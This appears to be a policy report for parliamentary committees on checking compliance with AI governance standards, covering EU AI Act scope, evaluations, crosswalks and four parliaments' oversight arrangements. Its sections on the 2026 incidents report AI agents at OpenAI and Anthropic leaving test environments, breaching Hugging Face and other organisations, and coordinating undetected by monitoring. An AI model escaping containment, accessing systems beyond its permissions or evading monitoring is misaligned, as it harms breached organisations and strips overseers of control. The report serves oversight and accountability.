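Self-reporting works only if the company notices the problem and recognises it as serious. In the wiki case, neither OpenAI nor the AI Office discovered what the agents were doing. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that almost everything known about that incident comes from the company responsible for it. A committee should therefore ask the breached organisation for its records too.

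### Institutes and independent evaluators

Independent evaluators can check some of what companies report. The EU code says these evaluators must not depend on the company for their finances, operations or management. The company's model report must describe the access it gave them or, if it used no independent evaluator, explain why one of the code's exceptions applies.

The value of an evaluation depends largely on the testers' access. Testers who have two days with the finished product may miss abilities they would find in two months with a version that has no safeguards. Members can ask how long the testers had, which version they examined, and whether the company could stop them from publishing.

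State bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute have no commercial interest in a release. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, and a tester in that position may hesitate to criticise a company publicly. The European Commission can require access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, under rules summarised in its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is still building its own evaluation capacity. Virkkunen said in July 2026 that the EU wanted additional capacity to be operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

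Members also need to know what an evaluator examined. A test of a model's hacking skills can show that it is dangerous, but not whether the company can contain it. Establishing that requires a review of the company's security, ideally by someone who tries to break out of the test environment.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two companies left their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission's response is the first real attempt to establish whether such events break an AI law.

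Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in late August that the Commission had used its new enforcement powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It had sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, which she did not name. Companies must by law answer these requests. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

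In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives October as the date of the requests to these two companies. That could mean a second round of questions or a different date for the first, and a committee should ask the Commission which.

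The questions covered three subjects:

- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- external evaluation, including how much access outside testers get and what companies do with their recommendations
- monitoring of how people use a model after release

The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. A national committee can ask its own cybersecurity agency whether the breaches affected organisations in its country.

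The European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. The panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the evidence that investigations were planned came from unnamed people, and the Commission had not found a breach. Opening proceedings would not establish a breach either, because the company can see the file and answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision on a fine.

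### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The Commission's case depends on whether the EU AI Act applies to these tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, but a company that plans to sell its models would struggle to rely on that exemption.

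Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty. The duty applies to providers of models on the market, but this was an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. He considers this a structural gap because companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

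The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives some support to this reading by saying that the Act does not apply to research and development before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

There are at least four arguments on the other side.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, is available in Europe. If it was already on the market during the test, the exemption for work before release might not cover it. But The Next Web reports that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released. An investigator would therefore have to establish what each model did and when Sol went on sale.

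The second argument relies on the duty to assess risk rather than the duty to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is vulnerable because a company may owe the duty only for the models it sells. OpenAI could have properly assessed the development of every model it released and still have failed to contain an unreleased one.

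A third possibility is that the company had already begun using the model internally. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the Act would cover a model that staff already used for daily work, even though customers could not buy it. Apollo acknowledges that the position of general-purpose models remains uncertain. Records of who used the model, and for what, would help settle the matter.

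The Act uses the phrase "test in real-world conditions" for planned trials outside a laboratory. A test that reaches other people's computers has arguably become one, but OpenAI did not plan to test its model on Hugging Face, so a court might find it odd to treat the accident as a trial.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This is the Commission's view of its own disputed powers, so it carries less weight than a court ruling would. The Commission's argument looks strongest for a model already on the market and weakest for one that OpenAI used only in experiments.

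The EU code avoids part of the problem because its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which expressly includes development before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope, so a signatory that ignored it during exempt research might not be breaking the law.

Even if such tests were completely exempt from the AI Act, other laws would still apply. Under Article 2, exempt research must comply with other EU law, including data protection law. National laws against hacking also apply, though many require intent, which would be hard to show for an attack that no person ordered.

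### One incident, several findings

The table applies six standards to OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face case, using public evidence up to 6 December 2026.

| Standard | Question | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | Has OpenAI published a safety framework with risk thresholds? | Met | The framework is public |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Did OpenAI adequately assess and reduce the risk of an escape? | Cannot be determined | Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, and OpenAI's replies are not public |
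| EU code of practice | Did OpenAI report the breach within five days of learning that its model was involved? | Cannot be determined | The committee would need the date OpenAI knew and the date the AI Office received the report |
| Paris Declaration | Did OpenAI comply strictly with rigorous safety standards? | No standard applies | OpenAI signed in November, after the breach |
| Council of Europe convention | Did OpenAI respect the convention's principles? | No standard applies | The convention is not in force |
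| A ban on AI systems leaving their test environment | Did a system leave? | It would be "not met" | OpenAI has confirmed the escape, but no government has adopted such a ban |

The last row shows part of the appeal of red lines. Under a ban like the one Volker Türk suggested, a committee would need to establish only one fact, which OpenAI has already admitted. Under Article 55, an investigator has to judge whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and needs internal records and expert advice to do so.

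The six steps can be applied to the row on the EU code. The commitment is the five-day deadline, and OpenAI is the duty-holder. Evidence of a breach would be an internal message proving that staff knew of the model's role more than five days before the AI Office received the report. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, so a notice exists. The missing evidence is the date staff learned of the model's role and the date the AI Office received the report.

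The committee can ask OpenAI when it first knew of its models' involvement and the Commission when the AI Office received the report, then compare both answers with Hugging Face's account. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so it must have known by then. If the AI Office received the report on 28 July, the finding would be "not met". A report received on 20 July might have been in time, but members would still have to find out when the company first knew. They should also ask whose knowledge counted, because an engineer may recognise a model's involvement days before a manager does.

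The finding changes again if the duty-holder is a government. The UK government promised binding regulation, but there was still no bill in October 2026, so the finding on that promise would be "not met so far", regardless of what OpenAI did.

### How inquiries go wrong

A committee may mistake a policy document for proof of practice. If a company's framework says that it monitors its agents during tests, that shows only what the company intended. Küsters reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the agents' coordination before the Hugging Face breach, and that staff noticed it about two months later because of an unrelated outage. To check practice, members should ask for the dates of recent alerts, what staff did about each one, and the result of the last exercise in which someone tried to evade the monitoring.

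Companies and ministers may also choose the standard that is easiest to meet. A company that has just lost control of a model can truthfully say that it published a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul. A minister can point to a good score on an international index. Both statements may be correct but leave out the commitment that matters. Before it hears witnesses, a committee can list every standard that might apply and record why it chose some and left out others. A witness who prefers a different standard then has to explain why.

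The remaining mistake is to report that a company or government is "compliant" without naming the standard. A committee could call OpenAI compliant based only on the first row of the table above, and readers would probably assume that the word also covered the escape. A usable finding includes the standard, the duty-holder, the date and the reason. A committee could write, for example, "On public evidence available on 6 December 2026, the committee cannot determine whether OpenAI met the five-day reporting deadline in the EU code of practice, because it does not know when the company learned of its model's involvement or when the AI Office received the report."

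## How much work this makes for parliaments, and how four of them organise it

A finding about a five-day reporting deadline covers one duty in one text, so a committee that wants to know how well its country complies overall has to repeat the check for every standard the government has accepted. Some of that work would remain even if all governments agreed on a limit, because somebody would still have to collect the evidence. The rest arises because the standards differ and because the committee often needs help from the people it is checking.

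### Where the extra work comes from

Comparing texts is the most obvious extra task, and it is ongoing because texts such as the OECD recommendation and the EU AI Act keep changing. After each change, a clerk has to find the affected rows in the comparison and check whether the old answers are still correct.

Differing definitions can make accurate figures look contradictory. UNESCO describes AI systems as ones that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. The OECD definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce their output. Suppose a welfare ministry runs 60 automated programs, of which 40 apply fixed rules that officials wrote and 20 learn from past cases. An official might report 60 AI systems to UNESCO and 20 to the OECD. A committee comparing the two reports could conclude that 40 systems were missing.

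Reporting dates don't match either. An official may describe the same police face recognition system under different headings in a report to UNESCO every four years, in yearly figures for the European Commission and, once the Council of Europe convention is in force, in a report under that convention. The committee then has to work out whether the system has changed or only the description.

At least 13 UK regulators have some role in regulating AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If a committee asks each of them how many complaints about AI it received last year, it can't simply add up the answers, because the same person may have complained to more than one. For example, a disabled applicant rejected by a recruitment tool might have complained to both the equality regulator and the data protection regulator.

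The committee may also depend on the government for expertise. Parliamentarians meeting in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 observed that executives and private companies often have greater technical capacity than legislatures, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). In the UK, for example, the AI Security Institute has some of the best knowledge of advanced models, but it is a state body, so a committee that uses its advice to judge government policy is relying on one part of the state to help assess another.

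Much of the evidence is abroad. Participants in Kuala Lumpur noted that data, models and cloud computing are often in different countries, which complicates national oversight. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

Parliaments add to their own work when several committees study the same technology. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists four other UK committees that have worked on related subjects. Including the Joint Committee itself and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, there are at least six. They look at different questions, but they may call the same minister and companies, and somebody has to check that their recommendations fit together.

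### The arithmetic of crosswalks

The seven international standards and one national AI law make eight texts. To compare every text with every other, a clerk needs 28 crosswalks:

8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28

Comparing each of the eight texts with the seven others gives 56 pairings, but this counts every pair twice, since comparing the OECD principles with the UNESCO recommendation is the same task as the reverse. Dividing by two leaves 28 comparisons.

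The alternative is to write one common reference, such as a list of practices described in neutral words, and match each text to it. Eight texts then need eight crosswalks. A ninth text would add only one more, rather than the eight needed when every text is matched to every other.

The reference itself takes time to write. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crosswalk takes a lawyer three working days and the reference takes 20.

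| Texts | Crosswalks between every pair | Working days | Crosswalks to a reference | Working days, including the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 6 | 15 | 45 | 6 | 38 |
| 8 | 28 | 84 | 8 | 44 |

On these assumptions, the reference saves time only when there are six or more texts. A country that has accepted only the UNESCO recommendation and the African Union strategy needs one crosswalk between them and doesn't need a reference.

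A country with eight texts has at most 28 comparisons to make, and it rarely needs them all. If the committee only wants to know whether national law meets the country's international commitments, it needs just seven, one between the national law and each of the other texts. A minister or campaigner who cites 28 as the normal number is exaggerating.

The count also gives every crosswalk equal weight, although the EU AI Act has 113 articles and the OECD recommendation is a few pages long. It leaves out the work of keeping crosswalks up to date, too. When one of eight texts changes, seven of the 28 pairwise crosswalks need checking. If each text is mapped to a reference instead, only one of the eight crosswalks needs checking.

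The shorter method loses some information. In a row on police face recognition, for example, one standard might restrict 80% of the situations described and another 50%. Both would get the answer "partly", but the table wouldn't show how much they overlap. The situations restricted by both could make up anywhere from 30% to 50% of the total. A committee that needs to know exactly where two laws agree must still read them together.

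Finally, a crosswalk compares only wording, so it doesn't include the time needed to find out what a ministry or company did, which will usually be the larger job.

### What the evidence on capacity covers

No one appears to have published a measurement of this burden in staff hours or money. The available evidence shows how active parliaments are and what they say they need.

The IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) tracks bills, inquiries, resolutions and debates. By 25 May 2026 it had recorded action in 68 countries, just over a third of the world's countries. Many parliaments have therefore begun, but a single seminar is enough for a country to be included. High activity can also mean duplication. Brazil's congress had more than 40 AI bills under discussion, and participants at a working session in Costa Rica said that three overlapping bills should be harmonised and consolidated.

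*Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), a motion that an IPU standing committee adopted in April, states that many parliaments face "significant capacity challenges" in keeping pace with technological change. It gives no figures and doesn't name the parliaments.

In October 2026 the UN Development Programme published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note on what parliaments consider most urgent, how they are starting to act and what support they need. This is useful for planning assistance, but the needs parliaments report are not a measure of their workload, since a parliament that has barely looked at the subject may not know what it lacks.

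The largest recent survey, the IPU's World e-Parliament Report, draws on 118 chambers in 89 countries and covers how parliaments adopt digital tools, including AI (Rey 2026, in *Governance, Data, Technology*). It does not cover how they scrutinise AI. A parliament could have an excellent policy on staff use of chatbots without ever having questioned a minister about face recognition.

The issue brief *Democratic control of artificial intelligence* identifies practical steps that lawmakers can take on extreme risks, according to the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page, so it is guidance and not a survey of capacity. A planned status report looks more promising from its title. According to the Parliament of Tonga, the Kuala Lumpur Declaration from the November 2025 conference asked all parliaments for progress updates by June 2026 and promised a consolidated status report that August. In early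 December the IPU's page did not list the report among its latest AI publications, but it may still have been issued, and a member of an IPU parliament can ask the secretariat for it.

People who deal with these difficulties have documented some of them: overlapping regulators, a shortage of expertise, and companies beyond national reach. The extra work of comparing standards and reconciling reporting dates is a reasonable inference from the differences between the texts, but they don't provide a basis for putting a number on it.

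A parliament could measure this work with little effort by having clerks on its AI inquiries record their hours under four headings: comparing texts, obtaining documents, finding expert advice and everything else. After a few inquiries, it would know whether comparing texts took 5% of their time or 50%.

### Ireland's cross-cutting committee

Most Irish committees shadow one government department. The Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence examines the use of AI across all departments, and is also responsible for improving parliament's and the public's understanding of the technology. According to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), a summary of a webinar held on 20 May, the committee has organised its inquiries by theme (democracy, education, justice, public services, and deepfakes and consent) and has consulted youth, disability and justice organisations.

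The Irish committee's main standard is the EU AI Act. The Irish government has divided enforcement of the Act among 15 sectoral regulators, with a new AI Office of Ireland to coordinate and support them. This means that people who know medical devices supervise them, but no single regulator can tell the committee how the Act is working overall. The committee will therefore depend heavily on the AI Office for combined figures.

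In an interim report in December 2025, the committee recommended strengthening the regulators' capacity and creating an observatory to study AI skills. It also wanted new provisions on privacy, data protection and copyright. The recommendations focused on preparation because many of the Act's main duties had not started.

Timing is likely to remain a problem. The committee has an initial mandate of two and a half years, and the IPU dates its creation to November 2024. If that date is right, the mandate would end around May 2027, but the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring start in December 2027. Unless the parliament extends the mandate, the committee will have studied preparations for these duties but will end before it can check compliance. According to the IPU, the early Irish experience already suggests that a permanent committee may be more suitable.

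The committee draws much of its expertise from the AI Advisory Council, a group of academics set up in 2024. Because the council also advises the government, committee members should ask whether a witness helped design the policy under discussion. Several leading AI companies have large operations in Ireland, which makes it easier to call them as witnesses but also gives the government an economic reason to keep them happy.

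### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's National Assembly left AI to an existing body, the Portfolio Committee on Communications and Digital Technologies, whose members already knew the ministry and the regulators. A presidential commission recommended a national AI policy in 2022, and the committee has been following the government's attempt to write one.

The proposal included a regulatory authority, an ethics board, an ombudsperson, an AI safety hub and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by algorithmic systems when nobody could establish who was legally liable. The government released a draft for public comment in early 2026 and then withdrew it. At least one commenter observed that sections of the draft had been written using AI. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the committee, concluded that AI governance must itself show the transparency and accountability it is meant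 to protect.

The withdrawal left the committee with no current policy text to judge the government against, so it has worked from existing laws. Members concluded that neither the Protection of Personal Information Act nor the Cybercrimes Act was written with biased algorithms, automated decisions or synthetic content in mind. The committee is now working with regulators such as the Film and Publication Board and intends to amend the Electronic Communications Act.

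The advantage of this approach is that the laws are already binding, so if a ministry mishandles personal data while using AI, the committee can ask questions without waiting for a new policy. The weakness is that the committee's remit is limited. A communications committee has the authority to examine a broadcasting regulator, but AI in hospitals or prisons normally falls to members of other committees, who may have no technical support. South Africa also signed the Call for Control in September 2026, so the committee can ask about the mandatory testing requested in that text.

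### The human rights inquiry in the United Kingdom

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights has up to 12 members, half from each House of Parliament. Under its terms of reference, it can demand documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers, but it cannot consider individual cases. It could therefore ask whether the law protects people treated unfairly by an algorithm, but could not decide whether a particular applicant had been wronged.

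The inquiry opened in July 2025 and ended with a report on 14 September 2026. The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Witnesses included the minister for AI, regulators, academics, campaigners and technology firms. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, advised the committee. Of the four parliaments' work, this gives the clearest idea of how much work a thorough inquiry takes, although the figures leave out staff hours.

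The committee used domestic law and the Council of Europe's AI convention as standards, and also looked at the EU AI Act as a possible starting point for new duties. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 59 numbered findings, including 20 recommendations to the government.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK law mostly applies when somebody puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls much more on users than on designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop the release if the risk is unacceptable. The committee called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body with the power to punish wrongdoing. It also said that having a human in the loop is not enough to make a decision meaningfully human. An official who approves 300 algorithmic decisions a day has about a minute and a half for each,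 and the committee's point is that such approval may not protect anyone.

The report also proposes red lines. It recommends banning AI that uses subliminal techniques, infers people's emotions or makes inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data. Rijo reports that the ban would also cover very powerful systems "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including systems able to escape human control. A public consultation would settle the precise list. Almost any powerful system carries some risk of serious harm, and the recommendation does not give the level of risk at which the ban would apply, so much would be left to the consultation.

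A new prime minister took office as the inquiry was ending, and the committee acknowledged many high-profile developments since it stopped taking evidence. The government had two months to reply. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which the campaign group published on 1 December, said that the reply had been due on 14 November and that ministers had not issued one. The committee can press ministers and publicise the delay, but it cannot make them accept a recommendation.

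### Kenya's conference report and AI bill

Kenya's parliament sent two members and two officials to the conference in Kuala Lumpur, and they reported to their Speaker in February 2026. Unlike the British report, theirs was meant to describe the conference and pass on its recommendations. The delegation did not question Kenyan ministries or companies, so its report provides no evidence of whether they had kept their commitments.

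For standards, the report refers to the IPU's 2024 resolution on AI and the declaration adopted in Kuala Lumpur. The declaration has 13 recommendations, such as reviewing privacy and anti-discrimination laws and scrutinising national AI strategies, along with a call for red lines. Both texts were written by and for parliamentarians. They set out what parliaments should do but impose no duties on ministries or companies.

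The Parliament of Kenya describes a "pacing problem", in which technology advances much faster than law and oversight. Senator Enoch Wambua, who led the delegation, said that legislation was lagging in many parliaments, including Kenya's, and that members and staff urgently needed sustained training. Participants also wanted to turn ethical aspirations into enforceable requirements, such as impact assessments, audit trails and clear lines of responsibility. Unlike a promise to be ethical, an audit trail is something a committee can check.

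Kenya also has an Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026. Ali A. Ahmed, a Kenyan member, cited it at the IPU webinar in May when he asked how parliaments can avoid both legislating too early, while AI is still changing, and waiting too long. A bill creates no duties until parliament passes it and it comes into force. Until then, a committee can use it to ask what the government thinks is missing from current law, and rely on data protection and criminal law if something goes wrong. Like South Africa, Kenya has signed the Call for Control.

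### How the four compare

| Parliament | Who examines AI | Main standards | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | A temporary committee covering all departments | EU AI Act | Interim report, December 2025 | Its mandate may end before high-risk duties start |
| South Africa | An existing communications committee | National data protection and cybercrime laws | Gaps identified in existing laws | The government withdrew its draft AI policy |
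| United Kingdom | A joint committee on human rights, alongside other committees | Domestic law, Council of Europe convention, EU AI Act | 20 recommendations, including an AI bill | No government reply by the November deadline |
| Kenya | A delegation to an international conference | IPU resolution and Kuala Lumpur Declaration | Report to the Speaker, February 2026 | Took no evidence on compliance in Kenya |

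The four parliaments differ in wealth, legal system and stage of work, so comparing them can't show which arrangement produces better oversight, but it does show what each tends to miss. A committee on communications may overlook the use of AI in hospitals, and a committee on human rights has less reason to study how a company secures a model during training. The Irish arrangement avoids such gaps but gives one group of members a very broad subject. Parliaments with enough members could combine the approaches, with existing committees examining their own sectors and a small central group keeping the list of standards and deadlines.

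Most of this work has been about what the law should require, and far less has checked whether a named body kept an existing promise, which often takes less effort.

### Staff, powers and political will

Common standards may matter less than they seem to, because a committee without enough staff or strong powers would struggle to check compliance with even a single text. With both, it could cope with eight different ones.

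In February 2026 Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the British inquiry that resources were the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut in real terms. Regulators said that existing equality law could largely deal with discrimination by AI and that they mostly reacted to problems because they lacked the capacity to look for them, Computer Weekly reports.

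Regulators have an interest in asking for money, and their evidence concerned discrimination and other rights harms. They also confirmed that they have no power to approve or refuse new AI products, so more money or staff would not let them stop a dangerous model.

Political will is harder to measure, but what governments do gives some evidence of it. The UK government has still not produced the bill it promised in 2024, and no disagreement between UNESCO and the OECD prevented ministers from drafting it.

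If every government adopted the same AI standard, the crosswalks would become unnecessary and ministries could use one definition in all their reports. But the Equality and Human Rights Commission would have the same budget, some developers would still be based abroad, and a minister unwilling to answer a committee could still miss the deadline.

If every parliament doubled its staff, committees would find missing records sooner and read more evidence, but they still could not say how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

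The objection is therefore right about most everyday uses of AI, where discrimination and data protection laws already set a standard but too few people enforce them. It is only partly right about the extreme risks of frontier models, because powers and staff are of limited use without a red line or risk threshold to apply.

The two problems also make each other worse. In the earlier example, comparing eight texts in pairs took 84 working days, which is about four months for a parliament with one available researcher and less than two weeks for a team of ten. Differences between standards that are a nuisance for the UK Parliament may be enough to prevent an inquiry in a small country's parliament.

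AI tools could reduce some of this work. South Africa's deputy speaker, Annelie Lotriet, has described using AI to handle large volumes of public comments, and members of the Irish parliament use Microsoft Copilot under controlled conditions. AI is also suited to drafting a crosswalk, provided that a person checks each cell against the original article. There is a conflict of interest, though, if a committee uses a company's product to examine that company's promises. Microsoft, for example, signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Declaration.

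### What a small parliament can do first

Tonga's parliament has 26 elected members, so it cannot copy a 14-month inquiry with ten hearings, but it can still do useful work by starting with existing law. The IPU recommends that parliaments map where data protection, cybercrime, equality and competition law apply to AI and where they fall short. A lawyer who knows the country's statutes can do this without knowing how an AI model works.

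Assigning the subject to named people also helps. The IPU's April motion asks each parliament to choose members and staff for exchanges with other parliaments. One member and one official are enough to begin with. They can keep a one-page record of which standards the government has accepted and when each report is due, so that this knowledge isn't lost after an election.

Questioning ministers takes little work. In March 2025 the legislative assembly of Burkina Faso asked the minister of digital transition to explain the country's progress and difficulties with AI, and then reviewed the policies he presented, according to the IPU. Argentina's congress has discussed a more specific request, for the security ministry to report on the structure, aims and main technologies of its new AI unit. The Argentine request is the better model, because a ministry can answer a question about "progress"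 in general terms.

An existing committee can often do the work. Australia's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which normally examines public spending, looked at how public bodies use AI and found inconsistent adoption and too little transparency. Almost every parliament has a public accounts committee, which could do the same because public bodies spend public money on AI systems.

The plan below is for one researcher with ten weeks, or 50 working days. The figures are only a guide.

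| Task | Days | What the committee gets |
|---|---|---|
| List the accepted standards and their reporting dates | 3 | A calendar of what the government owes and when |
| Ask every ministry which AI systems it uses, and chase the replies | 10 | A list of systems, and of ministries that did not answer |
| Map existing law against one important use, such as welfare payments | 12 | The duties that already apply, and the gaps |
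| Examine one system from that list in detail | 15 | Evidence on whether officials followed the rules |
| Hold one hearing and write a short report | 10 | A finding that names the standard |

The researcher can borrow a good deal from the British committee, whose report and published written evidence are free to read. Many of the questions it put to regulators would work in another country after small changes, but its conclusions need more care because they rest on UK law.

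A small parliament should leave tests of frontier models to others, because it lacks the laboratories and access to run them. It can ask whether its government receives results from a country that runs such tests. If the government doesn't, the committee can say so in its report, and the government will have to explain why it is relying on the developers' word.

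## Ways to align the standards, and how to judge a proposal

A small parliament that relies on another country's test results needs the two governments to agree on what those results mean. Governments could reach that agreement, or a much wider one, in five ways. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Route | What governments agree on | What can still differ | What a parliament gains |
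|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and crosswalks | What terms mean and how texts match | Every rule and limit | Less time spent comparing texts |
| Common evaluation methods and incident reports | How to measure and what to report | Every limit | Figures it can compare across countries |
| Mutual recognition of assessments | Whose assessments to accept | Rules and limits | Assessments its own country cannot carry out |
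| A narrow treaty | A few red lines | Everything else | A binding standard for the worst acts |
| A broad treaty with an inspecting body | Common thresholds and inspections | Stricter national rules, if the treaty allows them | Findings from inspectors who work for neither the government nor the company |

Governments can follow several routes at once, and the demanding ones usually depend on the easier ones. For example, inspectors cannot enforce a threshold until there is a way to measure it.

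### Shared definitions and official crosswalks

Governments could agree on what terms such as "AI system" and "serious incident" mean, then publish official crosswalks showing which requirements in their texts match. The US standards institute NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk in October 2023 between NIST's AI risk framework and Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify. A company that has followed one of them can look up which requirements of the other it has already met.

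Experts at the London meeting in December 2025 considered the OECD essential for developing shared vocabularies, according to The Future Society. They also suggested that UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, could write model laws, which are ready-made bills that each parliament can adapt.

A parliament would mostly save clerical work. It would no longer need its own lawyer to compare the texts, and a ministry could report the same number of AI systems to every international body. The effort required is also small, mainly officials' time and regular updates. But countries can use the same terms and still set different limits. Two countries may agree exactly on what a serious incident is, while one fines the developer and the other only files the report.

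### Common tests and incident reports

A shared evaluation method fixes the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the version of the model that testers receive. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised such a framework. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Future Society reports strong consensus among the London experts for making independent evaluation mandatory before release.

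Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment before a firewall stops it. If every company used the same form, and it recorded the date staff first knew of the event, a committee could check most reporting deadlines in minutes. The committee should be careful with totals, though, because a company that reports 40 near misses may monitor its agents better than one that reports two.

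Laboratories would need staff, secure equipment and access to unreleased models. Developers could train models to pass the test tasks if laboratories published them, but outsiders could not judge the quality of a test whose tasks were secret. One compromise is to replace the tasks regularly and publish the old ones.

### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition lets countries share a test result while keeping different limits. Suppose a Japanese laboratory finds that a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 20% to 35%. If Canada forbids any rise of more than 10 percentage points and the UK any rise of more than 20, Canada would block the model and the UK would allow it, and neither would need to repeat the test.

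Medicine regulators already work this way. Under a 2017 agreement, the United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US regulator first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state, finishing in July 2019.

The London experts discussed a scheme that could fit this route, in which governments would set acceptable levels of risk and licensed private certifiers would check models against them. A developer whose model failed might lose its operating licence. If several countries recognised one another's certifiers, one certificate could be valid in all of them. The experts based the idea on UL Solutions, a company that certifies product safety. However, a certifier paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so the certifiers would also need oversight.

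Parliaments in countries without laboratories would gain the most from recognition, but they could not summon a foreign tester to a hearing. One weak laboratory could also reduce protection in every participating country. Suppose laboratories in nine countries each catch 95% of dangerous models and the tenth country's laboratory catches 60%. If companies can choose where to have their models tested, protection in all ten countries may fall to 60%. A national law on recognition should therefore preserve the country's right to retest a model and to stop accepting a particular laboratory's results.

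### A narrow treaty on a few red lines

A narrow treaty would ban a few acts, require each state to make them illegal, and leave everything else to national law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) advocates this kind of agreement, and its organisers cite past international agreements as precedents.

Supporters disagree about which acts should come first. *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. This may be among the most serious dangers, but as the London experts pointed out, any cut-off would be hard to justify.

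Even a treaty on one subject, such as autonomous weapons, can take well over a decade. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, have discussed these weapons since 2014. At a forum in New York in September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument at the convention's review conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The institute co-sponsored the forum, so it was campaigning on the issue as well as reporting on it.

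A treaty would give a parliament a binding standard for some of the worst acts, and the parliament would usually see the text before ratification. But negotiations would take years, and the states that matter most might stay outside. The London experts broadly preferred to harmonise rules step by step through existing coalitions and laws, for example by writing red lines into public purchasing contracts, instead of waiting for a treaty. The Future Society, which hosted them, had helped to launch the Global Call less than three months earlier.

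### A broad treaty with inspectors

A broad treaty would set common thresholds for developing or releasing frontier models and create a body to check compliance. In Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and establish independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to include the whole world. Neither account of his remarks gives a threshold, so the framework could be anything from shared incident reports to a treaty with inspectors.

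Two leading developers have supported the most demanding version. OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had said the previous week that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible. A company risks little by making such statements while no organisation exists to act on them. Accepting an inspector before any treaty requires it would be better evidence of commitment.

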